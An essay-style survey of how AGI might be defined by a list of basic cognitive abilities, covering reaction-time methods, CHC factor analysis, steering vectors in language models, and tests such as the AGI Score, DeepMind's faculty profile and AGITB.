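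One approach keeps the old architecture in control and uses a language model as its source of knowledge. James Kirk, Robert Wray and colleagues, including Laird, connected a Soar-based agent to a language model to learn household and office jobs, such as tidying a kitchen. When the agent lacked a goal for an object, it prompted the model for several suggestions, checked them against what it knew of its surroundings and prompted the model to repair the faulty ones. It completed 77% to 94% of the tasks without human help and all of them when a person could confirm or reject its choices. *NL2GenSym* describes a related method in which language models write Soar's rules from instructions in ordinary language. In both methods, the language model replaces the programmer who supplied the counting rules, but the system then depends on what the model learned in training.

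The alternative is to put the language model at the centre and build the missing mechanisms around it. Joon Park and colleagues did this in 2023 for 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town. Their program recorded each character's experiences and retrieved those that were recent, important or relevant to the current situation, a method that clearly resembles activation in ACT-R. The model then used the retrieved memories to draw general conclusions and make plans. In the same year, Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed a general design for such agents, with working memory, long-term memories for events, facts and procedures, and a cycle in which the agent proposes, evaluates and selects actions. The cycle is close to Soar's, except that a language model can propose and evaluate the actions.

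Rosenbloom cites both projects as attempts to build broader architectures around language models, and regards combining the two approaches as one possible path to completeness. The combination also makes it easier to nominally satisfy a list of mechanisms. A programmer can easily add a database and call it "memory for events", but the agent may never look up the right event at the right time. Its score on a memory test will depend on the model, the database and the software that decides when to search. Testers would still have to choose tasks that need each mechanism and check that it works on them.

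## How evidence could identify the right set

Soar and ACT-R can calculate the same sum using different mechanisms, and NAND gates alone can produce the same truth tables as NOR gates alone, so results alone cannot identify the primitives. If the identification premise is true, other evidence must distinguish between sets that can produce the same results. Psychologists have looked for such evidence in how long people take to do a task, what they find easy to learn, and which test scores correlate.

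### How long a mental step takes

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Donders proposed timing a mental step by comparing two tasks that differ only in that step. In one experiment he gave people mild electric shocks to the feet. They took 0.067 seconds longer to signal which foot had felt the shock than to signal only that they had felt something. A similar choice between a red and a white light added 0.154 seconds. Gizmodo's *How We Figured Out the Speed of Thought* describes an intermediate task in which people responded only to shocks on the left foot. They were slower than in the simple task because they had to tell the shocks apart, but faster than in the full choice because they had only one response to make. Subtracting these times could therefore give separate estimates of how long people took to tell the shocks apart and to choose a response.

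The method relies on pure insertion, the assumption that a researcher can add a step to a task without changing the other steps. This could easily be false, because someone who must choose between two responses may prepare each of them less well. If that slows the movement by 0.02 seconds, the added step took 0.047 seconds, not 0.067.

*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a way to check the assumption of pure insertion with four tasks: a basic task, the same task with step B added, with step C added, and with both. If insertion is pure, adding B lengthens the task by the same amount whether or not C is present. Many researchers who used subtraction never ran a check like this. Sanders writes in *Reaction Processes* that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis before the late 1960s. Subtraction also requires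 a theory of which steps each task contains, so it can time steps a researcher already assumes but cannot discover new ones.

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, varied how often people performed a step instead of adding a new kind of step. He showed eight students a list of one to six digits, then a test digit, and timed how quickly they pulled a lever to answer whether it had been on the list. Responses took about 397 milliseconds plus about 38 for each digit on the list. He inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. They also seemed to go through the whole list even after finding a match, because stopping at a match would have made the extra time per digit half as long for "yes" answers as for "no" answers.

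But a system that compares all the digits at once, sharing a fixed capacity among them, would also slow down with each extra digit. Sternberg's data ruled out only parallel comparisons with independent durations. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, warned that serial and parallel processing sometimes look alike, though he thought researchers could and should tell them apart.

The additive-factor method, which Sternberg introduced in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), avoids pure insertion. The researcher keeps the task the same and makes particular parts of it harder. Suppose the task consists of stage A followed by stage B, one factor F affects only A, and another factor G affects only B. The average response time is then

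T(F, G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G)

so making both stages harder costs the sum of the two separate costs. If the combined cost is larger or smaller than the sum, F and G must affect at least one stage in common.

Andries Sanders and colleagues used this method in 1982 to study sleep loss. Sixteen people saw the digits 2 to 5 as patterns of dots and said a number in response. In some conditions extra dots obscured the digit, in some the rule was to say a different number (such as "three" for 2), and some sessions followed a night without sleep. Sleep loss added 17 milliseconds to response time when the digit was clear and 98 when it was obscured, so sleep loss and the extra dots affect the same stage, presumably the one that identifies the digit. The effects of sleep loss and the unfamiliar rule added up, to within about a millisecond on average. Sternberg concludes that sleep loss slowed people in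 identifying the digit but not in choosing what to say.

Other researchers compared performance on many whole tasks and concluded that sleepiness impairs all thinking. But every task may involve some perception, so damage to perception alone could lower every score. Anyone who infers a system's missing primitives from its scores on a set of tasks faces the same problem.

The additive-factor method has limits too. Additive effects can have explanations other than separate stages, and a researcher may find no separate stages because they didn't vary the right factors. The method also divides only one task at a time into stages. Sternberg hoped that different tasks would use different subsets of the same basic modules, which is close to the existence premise, but experiments on a single task cannot confirm this.

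### What people find easy to learn

People tend to prefer simple rules, but which rules are simple depends on the primitives they start with. With only AND, OR and NOT, "red or square" needs one operation. "Red or square but not both" needs five: (red AND NOT square) OR (NOT red AND square). If XOR is also a primitive, each rule needs only one operation. So if people find the second rule harder to learn, that is evidence that XOR is not one of their primitives.

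*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) applied this idea on a large scale. The study recruited 1,596 people online and asked them to work out the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". Each person saw 25 sets of one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and size. For each set, they judged which objects were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. The word had one of 108 meanings, from "circle" to "same shape as exactly one other blue object". On average, people were right 78% of the time, compared with the 56% expected from guessing.

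Piantadosi and colleagues then built a simulated learner for each candidate set of operations. The learner considered rules made from those operations, gave shorter rules a higher starting probability, and updated the probabilities after each labelled example. For each meaning, the researchers fitted the learner's settings to the responses of people who saw one sequence of objects, then used it to predict the responses of people who saw another. These are some of the results for the meanings that need only simple logical operations. Prediction scores closer to zero are better.

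| Operations available to the learner | Prediction score | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT, "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% |
| AND, OR, NOT, "if and only if" | −16,305 | 88% |
| AND, OR, NOT | −16,427 | 87% |
| NAND only | −16,816 | 84% |
| NOR only | −16,860 | 85% |
| None (single features such as "red" only) | −31,671 | 54% |

A set containing only NAND can express everything that the larger sets can, but it predicted people's learning significantly worse. For example, a learner with only NAND needs one operation for "not both circle and blue" and three for "circle and blue", yet people did better on "circle and blue". People's better memory for positive examples might explain this one difference, so the researchers also modelled memory and compared predictions across all the meanings.

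The data did not identify one best set. There was no significant difference between the richest set and AND, OR and NOT alone. When the researchers repeated the analysis, the same four sets ranked highest but in a different order. The advantage over NAND was also modest. Removing the learner's preference for short rules had a larger effect, reducing the variation explained to 77%. Much of the learner's success therefore came from that preference rather than from its primitives.

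Some meanings, such as "same shape as a blue object", require quantifiers, which are operations like "there exists" and "for all". Adding quantifiers over objects improved the predictions for the full set of 108 meanings, but adding quantifiers over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share", made them worse.

Piantadosi and colleagues say that their results concern what people find natural to learn, not what they are able to think. People can understand NAND, for example, even though the method rejected it as a basis. The best set is also not necessarily innate, because adults may have learned some of its operations in childhood. The method can reject proposed bases, but it cannot show that the best of them is complete. The experiments would also have to be repeated for a machine, which might learn different rules easily.

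### Which test scores go together

CHC theory came from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables called factors. The model is

x = Λf + ε

Here x lists one person's scores, f lists the person's level on each factor, Λ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and ε is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, including measurement error. With two factors, a person's score on test i is λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + εᵢ. If the factors are uncorrelated and all variables are standardized, the predicted correlation between tests i and j is λᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + λᵢ₂λⱼ₂.

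Take four invented tests and two different sets of loadings:

| Test | Solution A, factor 1 | Solution A, factor 2 | Solution B, factor 1 | Solution B, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mental rotation | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Block patterns | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

Solution A looks like a verbal ability and a spatial ability, while Solution B looks like a general ability and a tendency to be better with words than with shapes. Both predict the same correlations. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.71² + 0.14² = 0.52 in A and at 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52 in B. Vocabulary and mental rotation correlate at 0.71 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.71 = 0.20 in A and at 0.60² − 0.40² = 0.20 in B.

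Solution A is solution B with the axes turned by 45 degrees, and any other angle would fit equally well. For any rotation R, Λf = (ΛR)(Rᵀf), so the rotated loadings and factors produce exactly the same scores, and testing more people would not help choose between the solutions.

Researchers usually choose a rotation by the psychologist Louis Thurstone's rule that each test should load strongly on only a few factors, which favours solution A. The rule is a convention, but it is not arbitrary if the same factors keep appearing with different tests and different people. Researchers can also fix some loadings at zero in advance, which makes a theory easier to refute. For example, if one factor were purely verbal, the other purely spatial, and the two uncorrelated, vocabulary and mental rotation would not correlate, but their actual correlation is 0.20. If the factors instead correlate at 0.38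 and each test loads at 0.72 on its own factor, the fit is as good as before. The correlation between the factors then needs an explanation, and many psychologists attribute it to a general ability that influences both.

The hierarchy in CHC theory comes from repeating this step. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge, and his student John Horn extended the list. Separately, John Carroll reanalysed 461 data sets from earlier studies and published the results in 1993. Simpson and Twardy, in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, describe how CHC theory merged Carroll's eight broad factors with Horn and Cattell's ten. The merged version has ten broad abilities:

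- fluid intelligence
- crystallized intelligence
- quantitative knowledge
- reading and writing
- short-term memory
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- long-term storage and retrieval
- processing speed
- reaction speed

Each covers between two and fourteen narrower abilities.

Intelligence test designers widely use CHC theory, but its list of abilities is not settled. Carroll put a general ability above the others, while Horn did not believe in one. A 2012 version listed sixteen broad abilities. In 2018 Nicholas Benson and colleagues reanalysed some of Carroll's data sets with newer methods. They concluded that Carroll had probably found too many broad factors in most of them, and that few of those factors added much to general ability. The theory also depends on which tests people had already invented. Simpson and Twardy note that it does not directly cover attention, causal understanding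 or tracking and timing.

### Other explanations of the same correlations

Factors describe how people differ, so an ability that everyone shares equally, such as understanding a test's instructions, cannot appear among them. Researchers can partly solve this by testing more varied groups, such as young children or patients with brain damage. But the factors in one group need not match those in another, and people who lack the most basic abilities cannot take the tests at all. Missing these shared abilities matters for AI because a machine can lack something that every human test-taker has.

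The correlations also do not show that a general ability causes them. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation called mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from lessons in reasoning, for example, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. In their model, each ability eventually settles at

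xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Suppose there are two abilities and each M is 0.1. Then x₁ = (K₁ + 0.1K₂)/0.99, and x₂ is the same with K₁ and K₂ exchanged. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and vary equally, the two abilities correlate at 0.2/1.01, or about 0.20. That is the correlation between vocabulary and mental rotation in the invented example, and here no general ability produced it.

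In process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published in 2016, every test draws on several processes, and different tests share some of them, especially processes for controlling attention. Godfrey Thomson had worked out a simple version a century earlier, in which each score is a sum of independent processes that vary equally. If two tests each draw on ten processes and have two in common, their scores correlate at 2/10, or 0.20 again. In process overlap theory, the general factor summarizes this overlap and is not itself an ability.

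These theories imply different lists of primitives. If a general ability causes the correlations, it belongs on the list. If mutualism is right, the list should contain the separate abilities. If process overlap theory is right, the primitives are the underlying processes, and the broad abilities of CHC theory are mixtures of them. Defenders of general ability point out that scores on the general factor predict success at school and work better than narrower scores do, but a score that summarized many shared processes would also predict well.

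Following people over time can provide better evidence. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice and found that those who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa, as mutualism predicts. This supports the idea that the two abilities help each other, but it does not rule out a general ability as well.

Even an explanation that is correct for people might not apply to machines. Simpson and Twardy mention a program of only 960 lines, by Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, that matched average human scores on several IQ tests, although it scored 59, 84 and 60 on three others. The program could do nothing else, whereas a person with an average score can usually do many things that the tests leave out. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) compares language models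 to aeroplanes, which fly by entirely different mechanisms from birds.

Someone who wants to use CHC theory can reply that a claim of AGI is about what a system can do, so a list of human abilities is still a fair checklist. That is a good reason to use the theory to check a test for large gaps. It does not justify inferring from two tests of fluid intelligence that a machine has the rest of the ability, because that inference relies on correlations among people.

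### Whether the brain shares psychology's categories

Some neuroscientists hope that brain imaging can show which mental categories are real. They call a list of mental processes and the relations between them a cognitive ontology. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack showed that a common way of inferring mental processes from brain activity was weak. Researchers would see activity in Broca's area, a region important for speech, and infer that a task involved language. In a large database of experiments, the region was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8% of the others. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language should therefore be only about 70% confident after seeing activity there, since 0.19/(0.19 + 0.08) ≈ 0.70.

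Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues later trained a program to identify which mental process an experiment was about from patterns of brain activity. It could tell working memory, response selection and response inhibition apart, but it could not reliably identify task switching, which psychologists usually treat as a separate process. This suggests that researchers could use imaging to remove items from a list of primitives. The philosopher Michael Anderson goes further, arguing that most brain regions take part in many different kinds of task, so psychologists should expect to replace their categories rather than just locate each one in the brain.

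The psychologist Max Coltheart was sceptical that brain imaging could settle which cognitive categories are right. Psychological theories are about what the mind does, and two processes can be distinct even if the same tissue carries out both, as one chip can run two programs. If he is right, a category isn't refuted when it fails to match a brain region, and a match is only weak support for it.

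Imaging studies can also be circular, because researchers label their experiments with the categories they want to test. In 2015 Thomas Yeo and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for components in the results of 10,449 experiments without specifying the components in advance. They settled on twelve, and most tasks drew on several. But they still had to sort the experiments into existing types of task, and they needed a statistical criterion to choose the number of components, as factor analysts do to choose the number of factors.

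Many imaging studies also rely on subtraction, comparing brain activity during two tasks and attributing the difference to an extra process in one of them. Sternberg points out that this requires pure insertion, meaning that adding the process leaves the others unchanged, in the brain as well as in the mind. He adds that even a clear difference does not show that the extra process is a separate part, because a single different process in the second task could produce the same result. He recommends varying the difficulty of suspected parts within one task and checking whether different brain regions respond.

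### Primitives inside language models

Researchers can intervene in a language model much more precisely than in a brain. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. Earlier work found that adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations can make a model carry out a particular operation. Momennejad and Raileanu regard such vectors as evidence that researchers can extract and test primitives.

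Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, looked for primitives in Phi-4, a model made by Microsoft, where some of them worked. They gave it four kinds of problem: finding short round trips between cities, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and finding routes through networks. They sorted the activations from one layer into 50 clusters and read the text that the model was producing when each cluster was active. One cluster, for example, appeared when the model chose the nearest city as its next stop. They then made a vector v for a cluster and added it to the model's activations h as it worked on a problem:

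h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. These were the largest increases over the model's normal behaviour on the round-trip problem:

| Vector added | Share of routes that go to the nearest city next | Number of different routes | Words about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest city | +56% | +72% | +104% |
| Generate a route | +5% | +144% | +25% |
| Calculate distance | +22% | +37% | +199% |
| Compare and check | +30% | +48% | +707% |

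The vector for the matching operation increased each behaviour the most, which is good evidence that the clusters correspond to real steps. But most vectors also affected the other behaviours. Each figure is also the best result across several layers and strengths, so it is larger than the typical effect.

To show that two parts are separate, Sternberg requires one intervention that changes only the first and another that changes only the second. Lippl and colleagues came closer to this with a pair of vectors extracted from a simpler task. One made Phi-4 mention the first city of a route more often and the other made it mention the last city more often, with no significant effect on mentions of the other city in either case. Sternberg would still want a precise measurement of how small the nonsignificant effects were, because they may just be hard to detect.

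Some vectors also worked on different kinds of problems. Vectors from competition mathematics made Phi-4 produce more routes on the round-trip problem, and a larger share of those routes went to the nearest city next. This supports the idea that a model reuses the same steps across tasks. When the researchers added a vector for finding the end of a path to one for finding the larger reward, Meta's Llama-3-8B could do a task that needed both almost as well as if it had seen worked examples. The same method failed in some other models, so models may combine steps differently.

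The method does not determine how finely to divide the steps. Lippl and colleagues acknowledge that with more clusters, some of the 50 might have split into smaller operations. They propose that a primitive should be a step that researchers can cause by intervening. They could cause "go to the nearest city", but they doubt that anyone could cause "find the city nearest to the second city". This rule is better than an arbitrary stopping point, but it makes the list depend on the tools available, since a more precise tool could divide the steps further. The list also depends on the problems, because a step that none of the four kinds of problem requires would not have appeared in any cluster.

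## AGI tests built on a fixed list of abilities

Psychologists have not settled on one set of basic abilities, but test designers can take the best list available, write tests for each item and see which items a system fails. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for an early attempt in the mid-2000s as part of a programme to build agents modelled on the human mind. Shane Mueller and colleagues designed the test, called the Cognitive Decathlon, with tasks such as recognising objects, finding a route, copying movements, remembering events and learning words. DARPA ended the programme before anyone had built the agents. In 2008 Simpson and Twardy used CHC theory to find gaps in the decathlon and revise it, although the theory itself left out some abilities, such as attention.

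In 2012 Sam Adams and eleven other AGI researchers published a roadmap with fourteen areas of competence, including perception, memory and reasoning, but also motivation, emotion and building things. They proposed scenarios that would exercise many of these competencies together, such as a preschool for robots or virtual agents, and did not turn the list into a score.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems on abilities taken from CHC theory. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author of the paper. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and formed ten abilities for machines from the rest. Each is worth ten points, and the AGI Score is the total out of 100.

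| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out the rule behind a set of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
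| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing that a picture of an aeroplane lacks a wing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Deciding whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Drawing circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

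The total score depends partly on how the abilities are divided. CHC theory long treated storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would give GPT-5 61%.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into smaller ones and describe tasks for them, but they do not supply a dataset that a computer can run and score automatically. Anyone can grade a system, using the best tests available at the time. In science, a system earns one point if it gets the top grade in physics, chemistry or biology in the Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for college credit, and two points if it does so in two of these subjects. Induction is tested with Raven's matrices, puzzles that require finding the rule behind a grid of patterns. A system earns nothing for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring from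 the 50th percentile up to the 90th, and two for scoring higher. Testers give the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, so induction is worth up to four points. The rule for visual reasoning is stricter, and a system gets its two points only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether it can read a clock face.

These rules are much more definite than "generally smarter than humans". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that the ten-part structure comes from existing psychological theory, so a company cannot pass by excelling on a favourable subset of abilities. It adds that the score measures coverage of different abilities and does not require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. Although CHC theory originated independently, Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights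 and tasks for AI.

The standard for full marks is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require a result at or above the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten people could not score 100% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes a highly proficient person, not just someone with a degree. If AGI needs only the breadth and level of a human adult, a system could qualify without scoring 100%.

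GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. To test this ability, the grader gives a system some information, then about two days' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the information in a new session with external tools switched off. For example, a system that has seen a list of 10 to 20 words should name at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names should be correct.

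Hendrycks and colleagues think people overlook this gap because a model can use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses, which they call a capability contortion. For example, a programmer can put a whole codebase into a model's context window, so the model relies on working memory instead of remembering last week's work. This uses a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention and stops working when a task builds up weeks of material. A model that can search the internet has less need to recall facts reliably, but searching gives it no memory of its own past conversations.

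It is unclear why a system should not get credit for remembering with the help of long contexts or external tools. People with poor memories keep diaries, and we judge them by how well they manage. Hendrycks and colleagues would apparently accept a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's internal weights, so they do not object to added parts as such. Their practical complaints about long contexts are reasonable, but a tester could detect those failures by running the memory tests over several weeks with all tools allowed. Switching the tools off makes the test depend on how a system remembers as well as whether it does.

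The scores are also old. In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a later model. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra's much stronger mathematics results could not raise the total. Astra does not retain what it learns after a session ends, so it would probably still score close to zero for storage under the original rules.

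Co-author Adam Khoja estimated a 50% chance that some model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. The team thought that only continual learning needed a research breakthrough and that ordinary engineering could fix the other gaps. However, a system could score 95% with only half marks for memory storage.

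### Mean, minimum or profile

A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get an AGI Score of 90%. *A Definition of AGI* gives this example, with memory storage as the missing ability, and describes the result as a form of amnesia. It therefore recommends publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. It also compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits badly with a total that adds up separate abilities.

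Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets exceptional ability in one area make up for complete failure in another. Fourati proposes a family of averages instead. If a system's scores are s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, then

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, as p approaches 0, and it approaches the lowest score as p becomes more and more negative. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

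A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however well the system does elsewhere. Fourati avoids this by counting a zero as one-millionth. With that rule, the published profiles give these results:

| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 3 points out of 10 for memory storage | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| Full marks on nine abilities, none on the tenth | 90% | 25% | 0% |

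The result depends heavily on counting a zero as one-millionth, a value nobody measured. If a zero counted as 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% instead of 15%. Fourati also argues that GPT-5's 24% is close to its 10% to 18% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. Those benchmarks count the share of questions a model answers correctly, which is a different quantity, and agreement in two cases could easily be a coincidence.

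If every ability on a list is necessary for AGI, a system should be judged by its lowest score, because it must pass every item. The AGI Score meets this standard only when the pass mark is 100%, which requires full marks on everything. With any lower pass mark, such as 95%, strengths in some abilities can hide a gap in another.

The minimum score doesn't record progress on any ability except the weakest, and it is very sensitive to testing errors. Suppose a system has all ten abilities, and each test has a 95% chance of detecting the one it is meant to detect. If the errors are independent, the system passes all ten tests only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A profile keeps every score and avoids both problems, but it can't be used to decide whether a system counts as AGI until someone sets a pass mark for each ability.

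### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework uses a profile covering eight basic faculties and two composites, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point, not a definitive account of cognition. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems will probably have processes that people lack.

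Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Test the system** on many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, the questions should be private, and an independent body should check the tasks and results. The tasks should also vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. **Test people** on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
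3. **Compare them.** For each faculty, the tester calculates what percentage of the people the system outperformed.

This is a clear improvement on the AGI Score, which compares a system with people on some items but on others uses a benchmark score that its designers chose. The profile also includes a measure of uncertainty, because Burnell and colleagues warn that a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

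They describe several possible profiles but don't define AGI by any of them. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

Even the second of these is more demanding than it sounds, because few people are above the median at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, but if scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in 11 would be. A system could therefore be as capable as a typical adult overall and still not meet this standard.

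The two lists also differ in content. DeepMind lists attention and metacognition as separate faculties, but the AGI Score doesn't list them as separate abilities. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, while Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want testers to measure it. So a system could have everything on one list and lack something on the other.

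Burnell and colleagues thought existing benchmarks were not good enough to fill in a profile. The gaps were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, held a competition to find tests for these five abilities. Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 prize fund, took entries until 16 April 2026 and promised results on 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) is one entrant's account of building an executive-functions benchmark for the contest.

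Such entries can supply tasks for the first stage, but somebody still has to test a representative sample of people on them. The profiles in DeepMind's paper are of hypothetical systems, and nobody appears to have published a full profile of a real model.

### Twelve requirements for predicting signals

Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a list with no human abilities such as language or mathematics on it. Šprogar thinks that high-level intelligence can emerge from low-level processing of signals, and so tests only the low level. The system receives one string of ten bits at a time, such as 0001001000, and has to predict the next one. The bits have no meaning, which limits the usefulness of anything a system learned beforehand. Its twelve requirements are:

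1. Every copy of the system starts in the same state, with no knowledge of its environment.
2. The same inputs always have the same effect on it.
3. Every input leaves a permanent trace.
4. The order of the inputs matters.
5. It can learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is 1 twice in a row.
6. It eventually becomes unable to learn some longer sequences, but can always learn sequences of two inputs.
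7. It can adapt when the length of a repeating pattern changes.
8. Some sequences take it longer to learn than others.
9. How long it takes to learn a sequence depends on its past experience.
10. It can recognise a familiar sequence that contains an error.
11. It can apply a rule it has learned to an input it has never seen.
12. It always responds within a fixed time.

For example, the testbed, called AGITB, tests its eleventh requirement by giving a system patterns that move one place to the right at each step and then stop. The system then receives 0001001000 for the first time and must predict 0000100100. A copy that has not received the earlier patterns must fail to predict this, to show that the success comes from learning. Tests with random inputs run 5,000 times, and a system must pass every run of all twelve tests.

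Šprogar proposes the requirements as necessary but not sufficient for human-level general intelligence. He writes that an unintelligent system that met every requirement would refute this hypothesis. That is a mistake, because such a system would show only that the requirements are not sufficient. Only a generally intelligent system that failed one of them would show that they are not necessary.

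People are the obvious candidates for meeting the requirements, but nobody can check them properly, because that would mean copying a brain and comparing the copies. Some of the requirements also look doubtful. Taken literally, the third needs unlimited memory, which no brain has, though Šprogar treats it as an idealisation and tests it only over a limited period. The fifth is based on the fact that a neuron cannot fire again immediately after firing. It excludes any system that can learn a sequence neurons could not produce, and it is hard to see why this extra ability would make a system less intelligent.

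Šprogar also built a learner that passed all twelve tests, though Šprogar did not consider it intelligent in any meaningful sense. It combined a small neural network with statistics about which bits follow which and a built-in preference for explaining changes as short shifts of the whole input. Šprogar adjusted its settings after each failure until it passed. The tests are public, so a pass is evidence of intelligence only if the developers did not know about them, and Šprogar knows of no system that has passed under that condition. A test built on a fixed list of abilities is supposed to remain useful after its questions are published, because testers can write new ones. That works only if developers cannot predict how the new questions will differ from the old ones.

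### Whether every item is necessary

A deaf person who does not use speech could score at most 88% on the AGI Score, losing all ten points for auditory processing and two more for auditory working memory. But deafness does not prevent general intelligence, because hearing is only one way to take in information and language. Deaf people who sign, for example, have a full language that they take in by sight.

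A list could allow for this by requiring some adequate way to take in language, without specifying which. Burnell and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and by counting reading text directly, without seeing it, as a form of perception for AI. But they also say that falling behind people on any one of the ten faculties would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Whether a deaf person would fall behind on perception depends on how the tester combines hearing and sight into one score.

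Memory is a harder case, because the patient known as H.M. lacked the ability for which GPT-5 scored zero. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and repeat a short list of digits, but he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. In 1955 his IQ was 112, which is above average. Over three days of practice he got better at tracing a star while looking in a mirror, though he did not remember having done it before. He would probably have scored close to zero on the AGI Score's memory tests, which rely on questions about events from days earlier.

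If Molaison was generally intelligent, general intelligence does not require long-term storage. Long-term storage could still belong on the list if AGI means matching the breadth of a typical adult, which Molaison, who needed care for the rest of his life, no longer had. This defense is consistent, but it makes long-term storage part of a definition of human-level ability and gives up the claim that intelligence requires it.

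A better reply is that Molaison had learned almost everything he knew before the operation, when his memory worked. His case shows that a mind can keep reasoning with what it already knows, but not that a mind could become generally intelligent without storing anything. Today's language models are in a similar position because they learn during training and then mostly stop. If that comparison is right, a model's score of zero for storage is strong evidence that it cannot keep developing through its own experience, but weaker evidence that it lacks intelligence now.

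### Whether each item can be tested alone

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their tests mix abilities. Understanding a film takes hearing, sight and working memory, and questions about what other people believe require general knowledge as well as reasoning. GPT-5, for example, earned two of the four points for induction and was weak on the picture version of the puzzles. ZDNet Korea reported that the researchers suspected the model had trouble seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them. If so, GPT-5 lost marks for poor visual perception twice, once under reasoning and once under visual processing.

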